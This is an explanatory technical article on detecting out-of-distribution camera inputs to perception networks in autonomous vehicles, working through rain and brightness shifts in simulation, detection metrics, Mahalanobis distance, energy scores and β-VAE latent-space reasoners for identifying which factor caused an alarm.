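# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs to embedded perception networks, and finding their cause

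## What goes wrong when a perception network sees conditions it was not trained on?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, that an input differs from the model's training data. It matters most in machines that move, such as cars, drones and warehouse robots. These commonly depend on a perception network, a neural network that turns sensor data (here mostly camera images) into a label such as "pedestrian", a distance to the obstacle ahead, or a steering command. Such a network can perform very well in the conditions its training images covered but badly in others, and its output may look normal even when it performs badly. One remedy is to add a second network that receives the same images and raises an alarm when they are unfamiliar. *Efficient Multi-Class Out-of-Distribution Reasoning for Perception Based Networks* (Ramakrishna,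 Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2020) proposes a single added network that also identifies the condition responsible, such as rain or poor light.

Anything engineers add must fit on the computer the machine already carries. An embedded computer sits inside the machine it controls. Its processor and memory stay the same for years, several programs share them, and each program has a deadline. Cameras on such machines typically deliver a new image every 50 to 100 milliseconds, and a detector that takes longer falls behind. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds. Mistakes also have physical consequences, which makes the system safety-critical. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) reserve that term for domains where a failure can hurt people, damage the environment or cause substantial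 economic loss.

### A car that steers wrongly in heavier rain

*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab et al., 2021) describes a steering network that failed in heavier rain than it was trained on. The experiment used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator in which the experimenter sets rain, brightness and other conditions as percentages. The network, NVIDIA's DAVE-II, computes a steering value directly from a forward-facing camera image, with no separate step for finding lanes or obstacles. Its training images had rain between 0 and 50 percent. On a straight road with rain in that range, it steered accurately. At 60 percent, its steering became inaccurate and the car hit a side wall.

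The image changed, but the road and the correct steering stayed the same. Few human drivers would find the difference remarkable. (The percentage is a simulator setting and can't be converted to millimetres of rain per hour.) In another run, the steering was fine for the first ten seconds, then went wrong as soon as the brightness jumped halfway through.

Unfamiliar conditions can affect braking as well as steering. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built an emergency braking system in the same simulator. A network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from camera images, and a controller uses that distance and the car's speed to stop comfortably. Heavier rain could make the estimate wrong enough to cause a collision. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes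 a CARLA run in which heavy rain and a parked ambulance blocking part of the view badly reduced the perception system's confidence and dangerously delayed it. The run doesn't separate the effect of the rain from that of the ambulance.

### What "out-of-distribution" means

Training images come from a source made up of certain towns, cameras and weather. The training distribution is the probability distribution that describes which images this source produces and how often. Nobody can write this distribution down for camera images, and engineers only have samples from it. An input is in-distribution if the source would plausibly produce it, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if the source would never or hardly ever produce it.

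"Never, or hardly ever" covers two possible definitions of OOD, and *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) presents both. They use p(x), the density that the training distribution gives to an input x. On the stricter definition, x is OOD only if it lies outside the support of the distribution, the region where p(x) is above zero. On the looser one, x is OOD if p(x) ≤ η, where η is some small threshold. The two agree when η = 0. The looser definition depends on the units used to describe the input, because density does. Applying a reversible contrast curve to every image loses no information, but it can move some images across the threshold even though the scenes are unchanged. The stricter definition avoids this problem, but a single unusual training image is enough to make a whole condition count as familiar.

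Most work on driving uses the looser definition. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, count an image x with its correct label y as a corner case when P(x, y) ≈ 0 under the training data, but don't specify how close to zero P(x, y) must be. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that "out-of-distribution" has no generally agreed precise definition and that its meaning varies between applications.

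Ramakrishna and colleagues define causes more concretely. They treat each image as having a value for every factor, which is a condition that varies between images, such as rain, brightness or road segment. They consider a factor responsible if its value falls outside that factor's training distribution. For example, rain is responsible if its level is 60 percent and the training images only went up to 50 percent. A considerable advantage of this definition is that anyone can check the answer in a simulator.

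This definition also counts images as in-distribution when they fall into gaps in the training data. The eight scenes behind the main experiments contained rain at 0, 5, 40 and 50 percent, so an image with 20 percent rain counts as in-distribution although no training image had a similar amount. Those scenes also never combined heavy rain with strong brightness, but an image with both counts as in-distribution because each value is within its range. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes such gaps as holes in the training set and counts inputs that fall into them as OOD.

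The operational design domain, which is separate from the training distribution, is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer undertakes to show that the machine is safe. According to Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside that domain for a car built for the European market. But if the manufacturer promises safe driving in 60 percent rain and trained the network only on rain up to 50 percent, the heavier rain is inside the domain and still OOD for the network. That is arguably the worse situation, since the manufacturer has said the car can drive safely in those conditions.

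### Changed conditions, unknown objects, faulty sensors and rare inputs

The rain example is a change in conditions, or covariate shift, in which the distribution of images changes but the correct answer for a given scene does not. This kind of shift tends to affect the whole image at once. The standard example is a vision system trained on daytime images and then used at night.

An unknown object usually occupies only part of an image that otherwise looks ordinary. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier trained on pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists. When shown a deer, the classifier has no correct class to choose from and may label the deer a car with high confidence.

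A sensor fault corrupts the measurement of an otherwise normal scene, as when a failing camera delivers blurred images. These images can be statistically similar to images taken in fog, and Hodge and colleagues list both sensor faults and fog as causes of covariate shift. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), which classifies difficult driving situations, instead puts hardware and physical sensor problems in a separate layer. That separation seems right for someone who has to act on the alarm, because only the sensor fault calls for a repair.

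A network can also fail on rare inputs that belong to the training distribution. If a traffic sign appears in only a handful of training images, the network may never have learned to recognize it. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model can fail on such inputs even when conditions have not changed since training. An OOD detector may or may not flag them. In the statistical test that Cai and Koutsoukos use, an alarm on a single image can mean that the image is OOD or that it is an unusual in-distribution example, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

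These categories depend on the training set, so an input's category can change when the training set does. Rain, for example, is no longer OOD once the training set includes enough rainy images. Schmidt and colleagues mention an earlier taxonomy that lists traffic jams as anomalies, but some BMW and Daimler systems that drive themselves under limited conditions operate only in traffic jams.

Inputs also vary in how hard they are to detect. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) ranks faulty pixels as the easiest, followed by changes of weather, place or time of day, and then unknown objects. Odd arrangements of familiar objects and sequences of events that unfold over time are harder still. Rain and brightness are near the easy end of this ranking, so a detector that scores well on them may still miss harder cases.

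### Why the network's own confidence is a poor warning

Classifiers already output something that looks like a confidence, so a second network may seem unnecessary. The usual last step of a classifier is the softmax function. It takes a raw score z for each class and computes

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. They add up to 1 over the known classes only. There is no share for "none of these", so the deer's full 100 percent has to go to pedestrian, car, truck and cyclist.

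The exponential in softmax then exaggerates whatever lead one class has. Raw scores of 6, 2, 1 and 1 give the leading class 97 percent, and doubling all four gives it 99.96 percent. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a similar growth in scores occurs far from the training data. A ReLU network, the common type whose units pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero, computes a piecewise linear function. An input that moves far enough from the training data in one direction stays on a single linear piece, where the gap between the leading score and the rest almost always keeps growing, so confidence approaches 100 percent. The theorem removes any reason to expect low confidence by default, but it does not show that a rainy street in particular will get high confidence, because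 pixel values have a maximum and no camera image can move indefinitely far from the training data.

Valdenegro-Toro reproduces a 2019 study that corrupted test images at five levels of severity. Corruption widened the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy for every method tested, and heavier corruption widened it more. He also describes a network trained on handwritten digits and then given pictures of clothing. Its uncertainty was very low for some clothing images and high for some digits, so no threshold would have separated the two sets cleanly. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) lists similar complaints going back to 2016.

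On familiar kinds of image, a network's confidence is informative but too high. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), an image classifier had an average confidence of 98.1 percent and an accuracy of 92.4 percent, yet its confidence ranked its errors better than a measure of each image's distance from the training data did. Confidence becomes untrustworthy when conditions change, which is when a driver would most want a warning.

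Better estimates of uncertainty exist, but many are slow to compute. One popular method runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Nitsch and colleagues used 100 runs per input when they compared their method with this one, and judged the repeated runs unsuitable for a car's limited computer. The steering network in the running example has no softmax, and outputs only an angle, with no measure of confidence.

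### A detector beside the network

Ramakrishna and colleagues tested a design that leaves the steering network unchanged. Each camera image goes to the steering network and, in parallel, to a detector. The detector computes a score s(x) for how unlike the training data the image is, and reports OOD when the score, or a quantity computed from several scores, passes a threshold. A decision manager sends the network's steering value to the wheels unless the detector reports OOD, in which case it uses the output of a backup controller. Other components called reasoners, one for each factor of interest, report whether that factor is the cause, so that the response can depend on it.

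Hodge and colleagues would call this detector a wrapper, a second algorithm around the model. A filter instead uses the model's own internal features, and needs less computation because only one algorithm runs. The wrapper's result is independent of the network, and it also works with networks that output only a steering angle. However, a detector that looks only at images cannot tell whether the steering network would have made a mistake. It may flag a new roadside building that doesn't affect the steering, and miss a rare but in-distribution image that does.

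The test was also easier than real driving in some respects. The simulated car moved at 0.5 metres a second and processed 13 images a second, so it advanced about 4 centimetres between images. At 50 kilometres an hour, it would advance over a metre. The backup controller was CARLA's built-in autopilot, which steers using information taken directly from the simulator and needs no images of the road. Real cars have no equivalent.

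### How to count a detector's mistakes

Suppose someone tests a detector on 1,000 images, 100 with rain beyond the training range and 900 within it. The counts below are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| In-distribution images | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of OOD images that set off the alarm, here 80 / 100 = 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of in-distribution images that set it off, 45 / 900 = 0.05. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified, 80 / 125 = 0.64. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), about 0.71 here, and is low if either is low. Accuracy is misleading here because a detector that never raises an alarm would score 90 percent, close to this detector's 93.5 percent.

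Precision depends heavily on how common OOD images are in the test. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of OOD images and has a false positive rate of 0.05. If only 100 of 100,000 images are OOD, which is closer to ordinary driving, it catches 80 of them but also raises 4,995 false alarms, so its precision is under 2 percent. At 13 images a second, that is a false alarm about every 1.5 seconds. A published F1 score is therefore of little use for predicting performance on the road unless the share of OOD images in the test set is also reported.

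The 2021 paper by Ramakrishna and colleagues defines precision and recall correctly in words but swaps their printed formulas. The swap doesn't affect F1, which treats the two symmetrically, but the paper's separate precision and recall figures need more careful reading.

These numbers all come from a single threshold. At a lower threshold, the invented detector might catch 95 of the OOD images but raise 180 false alarms, giving a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.20. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. Joining the points for these two thresholds and the curve's end points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.93. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. It is 0.5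 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it does not depend on how common OOD images are. But a working car needs a detection threshold, which AUROC does not provide, so Hodge and colleagues recommend writing the requirement as a maximum false positive rate at a stated true positive rate. AUROC also depends on which OOD images the tester picked. Images closer to the training data are harder to separate from it, and a street at 60 percent rain is presumably close to one at 50. Success on one set of OOD images does not guarantee success on another. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, good performance at rejecting photographs of house numbers did not transfer to photographs of faces, where several well-known detectors did poorly.

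## What does "multi-class" mean for such a detector?

"Multi-class" has two meanings in work on OOD detection, and they require different methods. In most research, the classes are the kinds of object a network can recognise, such as pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists, and an input is OOD if it fits none of them. *Detecting What Matters* (2025), a paper on object detection in cars, defines OOD this way. Benchmarks often use this definition too. The five in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) contain animals, unusual vehicles, and small obstacles such as boxes and debris on the road.

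The title of the 2020 paper by Ramakrishna and colleagues uses "multi-class" to refer to factors of the scene, such as rain and brightness. The detector is meant to report which of these factors are outside their training range.

A scene with a deer on a dry road at noon may be OOD only because of the deer, while a scene with a car in 60 percent rain may be OOD only because of the weather. A detector built for one of these cases may well miss the other.

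"Multi-label" is a more exact word than "multi-class" for such a detector. In machine learning, "multi-class" normally means that exactly one of several labels is correct, and "multi-label" means that any number of them can be correct at once. Scene factors are multi-label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE* (Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2020) shows a street image with the labels clear weather, morning, low traffic and no pedestrians. Several factors can also be out of range at once, so rain and brightness alone allow four answers, and ten factors allow 1,024. The paper also uses "multi-label" when it states the problem.

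### Distance to the nearest object class

A popular method for object classes measures how far an image lies from each class the network knows. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents this method, which is designed to work with existing classifiers without retraining them. It uses a vector of features f(x), the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, which summarise the image just before the network computes its class scores.

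Before the detector goes into use, an engineer passes the training images through the network and computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class c. The engineer also computes a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely each feature varies around its class average and which features rise and fall together. All classes share the same Σ. For a new image x, the detector computes

D_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

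for every class and takes the smallest result as its OOD score. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Because of the factor Σ⁻¹, a deviation counts for less in a direction in which the features normally vary a lot.

Suppose a network has two features and two classes. The mean feature values are (2, 4) for pedestrians and (12, 4) for cars. The first feature has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The distance from an input to a class mean is then the squared difference in the first feature divided by 9, plus the squared difference in the second.

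| Image | Features | Distance to pedestrians | Distance to cars | Classifier's probability for "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 4) | 16/9 ≈ 1.8 | 36/9 = 4 | 75% |
| B | (2, 8) | 16 | 100/9 + 16 ≈ 27.1 | 99.6% |

Images A and B are both 4 units from the pedestrian average in Euclidean distance, but a deviation of 4 is ordinary in the first feature and very large in the second. If each class follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 5 percent of its own images have a squared Mahalanobis distance above 5.99. A threshold of 5.99 on that distance accepts A and flags B.

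The last column gives the probability that a classifier would compute from the same two distributions if both classes were equally common. It is higher for B, the image that looks like neither class. B's odd second feature adds 16 to its distance from each class. The detector's score includes this 16, but the classifier's probability is unaffected because it depends only on the difference between the two distances.

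The method depends on the Gaussian assumption. Lee and colleagues support it with the theoretical result that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to exactly the softmax formula that classifiers use. The converse doesn't hold, because a softmax classifier can be accurate even if its features are far from Gaussian. Lee and colleagues conclude only that the features might be Gaussian.

Their experiments were still encouraging. They gave photographs of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the familiar images, the network's softmax confidence detected 32 percent of the house numbers, and the plain distance detected 55 percent. Two additions raised this to 96 percent. One combines distances from several layers, and the other shifts each image's pixels slightly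 towards the nearest class before measuring the distance. The pixel shift needs a backward pass and another forward pass through the network for every image, which is a lot of computation for a car's computer.

How well the distance works also depends on the network, and the network's accuracy does not reliably predict it. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared 44 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, the distance missed 58.2 percent of OOD images with one network and 31.3 percent with another, although the first network was more accurate.

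They traced the poor results to the length of the feature vector. In networks where the method did badly, this length varied much more than it would under a Gaussian distribution. Images with short vectors got low OOD scores whether they were familiar or not. All-black and single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the detector often misses them. That would be a problem in a car, where a covered or broken camera may produce such images.

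Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the averages and the covariance. This improved detection consistently across the 44 networks, and the best network then missed 18.4 percent of out-of-distribution inputs. The results are good evidence that the original method was losing accuracy for an avoidable reason, though the tests used no road scenes.

### The same distance on road scenes

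In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) tried the Mahalanobis distance on segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. They took three networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images mostly from German cities, and tested them on Cityscapes and three other driving datasets.

Their version differs from that of Lee and colleagues. It uses the network's final outputs for 19 classes instead of its internal features. Each class has its own covariance matrix, computed from up to a million correctly labelled training pixels. The method measures the distance to the class the network predicted, rather than to the nearest class, and rejects pixels beyond a distance threshold.

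Henriksson and colleagues measured errors among the remaining pixels using intersection over union (IoU). For a given class, this is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to it, divided by the number that either the network or the human annotator assigns to it. They defined risk as 1 − IoU and set a hypothetical safety requirement of at most 15 percent risk with at least half of the pixels kept.

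The table gives the results for DeepLab with a ResNet101 backbone, the network that did best outside Cityscapes. The AUROC here measures how well the distance separates pixels to keep from pixels to reject.

| Test images | IoU before rejection | AUROC | Pixels kept at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation set | 81.0% | 0.88 | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, validation set (Karlsruhe) | 74.7% | 0.79 | 93.5% |
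| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 68.8% | 0.69 | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 57.5% | 0.73 | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 57.3% | 0.69 | 0.07% |

Rejecting a few percent of the pixels was enough to meet the requirement on KITTI-360, but the detector had to reject nearly all of them on the American and Israeli images. The distance was also worse at identifying errors on the datasets where the network made more of them. With another of the networks, PSPNet, a stricter threshold sometimes increased the risk because it removed correct pixels before wrong ones. The claim in the paper's abstract that risk falls drastically even on unseen datasets seems too strong given these results.

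Even so, the figures are a best case. For each image, Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds between that image's smallest and largest distances, which they say is infeasible in live use. Unfamiliar streets are only one reason for the decline. The datasets also differ in camera position and image shape, and A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does.

### A separate threshold for each class

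A detector with one threshold for all classes can produce far more false alarms for some classes than for others. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) reports results for single thresholds meant to flag 5 percent of familiar images. One of the networks tested recognises 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and an image counted as OOD if its largest raw class score fell below the threshold. For the worst-affected kind of sign, 24 percent of the images set off a false alarm, while for the least affected, none did.

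This matters when the mix of objects changes. Suppose the worst-affected sign makes up 2 percent of all signs in the test data, the other signs have a false alarm rate of 4.6 percent, and the overall rate is 5 percent. On a route where the worst-affected sign makes up 20 percent of the signs, the overall rate rises to about 8.5 percent, although every sign is familiar.

Guarrera and colleagues instead give each class its own threshold. The network first predicts a class, and the detector then applies the threshold for that class. False alarm rates for the 43 signs stayed between 5 and 7 percent. The rates are probably this even because Guarrera and colleagues set the thresholds on the same images they used to count the alarms, so the rates should vary more on new images.

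Separate thresholds can also let more OOD images through. The share of OOD images missed rose from 57 to 65 percent for a network with 1,000 ImageNet classes, but only from 33 to 35 percent for the traffic signs. Driving data also has many rare classes, and a handful of images is too few to set a meaningful threshold for a class.

### Energy scores and images with several objects

The energy score also uses the raw class scores z_j. In its simplest form it is

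E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j),

and a higher value suggests an OOD input. The raw scores 6, 2, 1 and 1, for which softmax gives 97 percent, have an energy of −6.03. Subtracting 6 from each score leaves the 97 percent unchanged, but the energy becomes −0.03. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, and the energy also reflects how high they are.

This helped in the traffic-sign test, where the energy score missed 32 percent of OOD images and softmax confidence missed 50 percent. The largest raw score alone did almost as well as the energy score, missing 33 percent. This is expected because Guarrera and colleagues show that, ignoring sign, the two differ by at most the logarithm of the number of classes.

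The formula assumes that each image has one correct class, but a street image usually contains several kinds of object. A multi-label network therefore makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label. Each decision is like a small classifier with two classes, "present" with score z_j and "absent" with score 0, so its energy is −log(exp(z_j) + exp(0)). Adding these up over all labels gives

E(x) = −Σ_j log(1 + exp(z_j)).

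A network with four labels might output 4, 4, −3 and −3 for a street with a car and a pedestrian, which gives an energy of −8.1. For a street with only a car, it might output 4, −3, −3 and −3, which gives an energy of −4.2. The largest output is 4 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the extra evidence from the pedestrian.

An empty road, however, might give −3 for every label and an energy of about −0.2. It would then look more unfamiliar than either street, even though car cameras record empty roads very often. A detector that used this score alone could raise many false alarms on a quiet road at night.

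### Checking that recognised attributes fit together

A stop sign is a red octagon. If one network recognises a stop sign and others recognise a blue circle in the same image, something is wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, by Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, uses such contradictions to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Three separate networks recognise the type, colour and shape of a German traffic sign, and a logic program checks their outputs against rules such as "if it is a stop sign, it is red and octagonal".

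The networks can produce 1,720 combinations of answers, and the rules allow 43 of them, one for each type of sign. Any other combination counts as OOD. If the combination is allowed, the detector checks the softmax confidences of the three networks, so it can still flag an OOD image that satisfies the rules.

On traffic signs, the complete method reached an AUROC of 0.9985. The rules alone scored 0.861, and the three confidences without them scored 0.9977, so the rules contributed very little. The test was also easy, because the OOD images were textures, scenes and everyday objects. Foreign traffic signs would have been a harder and more useful test.

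The comparison is another sign that the Mahalanobis distance depends heavily on the network. It scored 0.997 here, but it missed 75 percent of the OOD images when Guarrera and colleagues tested it on a different set of them, using a different network trained on the same signs.

When Kirchheim and colleagues tried the method on 16 kinds of primate, with eight networks, the rules lowered the AUROC from 0.959 to 0.922. More networks mean more chances for one of them to be wrong, and a single error can be enough to make a familiar image look contradictory. If each network is correct 99 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are correct 97 percent of the time, but all eight only 92 percent.

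Some of those false alarms would presumably still be useful in a car, because they flag images that the classifier got wrong. The classifier misclassified 46.8 percent of the familiar primate images that the method rejected, compared with 18.6 percent of familiar images overall. The score still counts rejecting a misclassified familiar image as a mistake, because the image is in-distribution.

A broken rule also shows the engineer why a label is doubtful. In one example, the classifier labelled an unrelated image a priority-road sign with 100 percent confidence, but the other networks recognised a red square, where the rules require a yellow one. However, the check does not identify unfamiliar conditions. A stop sign in heavy rain is still a red octagon, so it breaks no rule as long as the networks recognise its colour and shape.

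### One classifier for each factor

The steering network that failed in heavier rain has no object classes, so none of these methods fits it directly. An established way to handle scene factors is to train a one-class classifier for each one. Such a classifier learns only from normal examples and flags inputs that do not resemble them.

Ramakrishna and colleagues compared their detector with two other types. Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal images close to a single point and uses an image's distance from that point as its score. The other type is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a few probability distributions and rebuilds the image from them. A VAE trained only on normal images should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as the score.

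To build a chain of these classifiers, engineers divide the training images into partitions, one for each factor. In the 2021 experiments by Ramakrishna and colleagues, the rain partition held scenes with 5, 40 and 50 percent rain, and the brightness partition held scenes with 9, 25 and 40 percent brightness. One classifier handled rain and another handled brightness. An OR operator joined them, so the chain raised an alarm if either classifier did. Although this is called a chain, no classifier passes its result to the next. To find the cause, an engineer checks which classifier raised the alarm.

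Each additional factor requires another network, with its own training images, threshold, memory and processing time. Ramakrishna and colleagues count 38 labels in nuScenes, a large collection of annotated street scenes, so a full chain would need 38 networks. They project that the VAE version would use 136.8 gigabytes of memory. Their alternative uses a single encoder for all the factors.

The classifiers could share their early layers, which would save some computation. But Kirchheim and colleagues kept their networks separate because they suspected that sharing layers would make the networks err on the same inputs.

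Combining classifiers with OR also raises the false alarm rate. If each classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar images, and these errors are independent, two classifiers together flag almost 10 percent, ten flag 40 percent, and 38 flag 86 percent. To bring the combined rate for 38 classifiers back to 5 percent, each would need a false alarm rate of about 0.13 percent, and with thresholds that strict, they would miss more of the images they should flag. The combined rate would grow more slowly if the classifiers made errors on the same images, so shared layers might help, while making the cause harder to identify.

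### Why correlated factors spoil the partitions

A clean partition would isolate one factor. In a simulator, the experimenter can change the rain and leave everything else alone, but real rain tends to come with dark skies, wet reflections and fewer people on foot. Sundar and colleagues could only divide nuScenes into "approximate partitions", in which one factor is fixed and the others still vary. Their daytime partition, for example, held 1,000 daytime images with varied traffic and weather.

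Suppose an engineer trains a one-class rain classifier on 1,000 dry images, of which 980 happen to be bright. Nothing in the training identifies dryness as the property that matters, so the classifier learns whatever the images have in common, and brightness is probably easier to learn than the absence of raindrops. The classifier may then mistake a dry but dark street for a rainy one.

Sundar and colleagues built one detector for traffic and another for pedestrians, but used the same images for both. The training images showed light traffic and no pedestrians, and the OOD test images showed heavy traffic with pedestrians. Because the two factors always changed together, the test could not show whether the pedestrian detector was responding to pedestrians or to cars.

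There is some reason to suspect that cars triggered the pedestrian detector. Sundar and colleagues report that none of their networks could reconstruct the pedestrians in an image, yet the pedestrian detector flagged every OOD test image. Since its network apparently can't represent pedestrians, the perfect score is hard to take as evidence that it detects them.

### Why a new road can set off every classifier

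Ramakrishna and colleagues also drove the simulated car along a road segment that was missing from the training images. The buildings and traffic lights were new, but rain and brightness stayed within their training ranges. The rain and brightness classifiers both raised an alarm, with Deep SVDD as well as with the VAEs, so the chain correctly detected an unfamiliar scene but misidentified the cause.

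As with correlated factors, a rain classifier trained on images from only a few roads learns those roads as well as the rain. Its score measures how far an image differs from the training images in any respect, and it is called a rain classifier only because of how the engineer chose those images.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the classifiers were selective in other tests. The brightness classifier mostly missed an increase in rain alone, and the rain classifier mostly missed a change in brightness. Perhaps new buildings and traffic lights alter so much of the image that it falls outside every classifier's familiar range, while more rain alters it less. Ramakrishna and colleagues did not test this.

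Adding a road classifier to the chain would not solve the problem, since the other two would still raise alarms. The engineer also cannot treat two simultaneous alarms as a sign of a new road, because heavy rain combined with strong brightness should produce the same pattern. With only these two classifiers, the chain cannot report that a scene is unfamiliar for a reason other than rain or brightness.

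## How can one encoder show which condition has changed?

Ramakrishna and colleagues replaced the chain of classifiers with a single VAE whose encoder maps each image to 30 latent variables. They looked for one latent variable that responds to rain and another to brightness. On a new road, those two should stay roughly the same while other variables change.

In 2020, Sundar and colleagues trained one VAE per factor for nuScenes. Ramakrishna and colleagues, an overlapping team, moved to a single VAE in a work-in-progress paper the same year. Their 2021 paper turned this into a procedure that divides the training images by factor, searches for good VAE settings, and ranks the latent variables by how strongly they respond to each factor.

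### How a VAE describes an image

The encoder receives an image and outputs the mean μ and variance σ² of a Gaussian distribution for each latent variable. The VAE draws a number z = μ + σε from each distribution, where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The decoder then rebuilds the image from these numbers alone.

The noise limits how much a latent variable can convey. Suppose a dim street gives a mean of 0.1 and a bright one gives 0.5. With σ = 0.05 the decoder can easily tell them apart, but with σ = 1 the draws from the two streets mostly overlap.

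If training only rewarded good reconstruction, the encoder could escape the noise by making the variances tiny and spreading the means far apart. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, the paper that introduced the VAE, prevent this with a second term in the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

loss = reconstruction error + Σ_i KL_i

The second term penalises each latent variable for departing from the standard normal distribution, the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Many papers instead maximise the negative of the whole expression, which they call the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The decoder is only needed for training, so the detector in the car consists of the encoder and some arithmetic on its outputs.

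### The Kullback-Leibler divergence of one latent variable

The penalty KL_i is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much a distribution q differs from a distribution p. It is the average of log q(z) − log p(z) over values z drawn from q. It is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. It is not a true distance, because swapping q and p generally changes the result (Muñoz and Ramele, 2026, *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*).

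For one latent variable, q has mean μ and variance σ², and p is the standard normal. The difference of the two log densities is

log q(z) − log p(z) = −½ ln σ² − (z − μ)²/(2σ²) + z²/2.

Over draws from q, (z − μ)² averages σ² and z² averages μ² + σ². Substituting these gives the closed form

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

| Mean μ | Variance σ² | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
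| 1 | 0.1 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.70 |
| −2 | 0.1 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5.20 |

KL divergence is measured here in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A latent variable that has μ = 0 and σ² = 1 for every image has a KL divergence of zero and gives the decoder no information. An informative latent variable has small variances and a mean that changes from image to image.

After training, the same formula gives the OOD score. If a street is brighter than anything in the training images, the encoder ideally pushes the mean of some latent variable beyond its usual range, and the μ² term then raises the KL quickly. Training does not guarantee this, since the encoder has never processed such an image.

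The formula also discards the sign of the mean. If a latent variable has a mean of −2 on dim streets and 2 on bright ones, its KL is 2.70 on both. A reasoner based on KL can therefore report that brightness is unusual but not whether the street is too dark or too bright, even when the encoder's output contains that information.

### What raising β above 1 does

A β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a constant β:

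loss = reconstruction error + β Σ_i KL_i.

With β = 1 this is an ordinary VAE. Suppose one latent variable encodes the amount of rain, has an average KL of 2, and reduces the reconstruction error by 2.5. At β = 1, using this variable lowers the loss by 0.5. At β = 1.4, its KL term adds 2.8, so using it raises the loss by 0.3, and training will tend to make it less precise or stop using it. A higher β therefore leaves less information in the latent variables and makes the reconstructed images blurrier. Ramakrishna and colleagues found that their latent variables had become uninformative at β = 1.9.

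The benefit they wanted in return was disentanglement, the degree to which each latent variable responds to one factor and not to the others. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, give a very simple example. Their images showed a blurred dot on a black background, and the only factors were its horizontal and vertical positions. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four latent variables, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used exactly two. (That β can't be compared directly with 1.4, because the effect of β depends on how the program scales the reconstruction error. Adding up the errors of all pixels instead of averaging them calls for a much larger β.)

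Two latent variables that each mix rain and brightness could hold the same information as one variable for rain and one for brightness, so it is not obvious why each variable should match a factor that people recognise. Burgess and colleagues suggest that some factors help reconstruction more than others, so it is useful to record some more precisely than others. Because the encoder sets a separate variance for each latent variable, it can give rain and brightness different precision only if they are in different variables.

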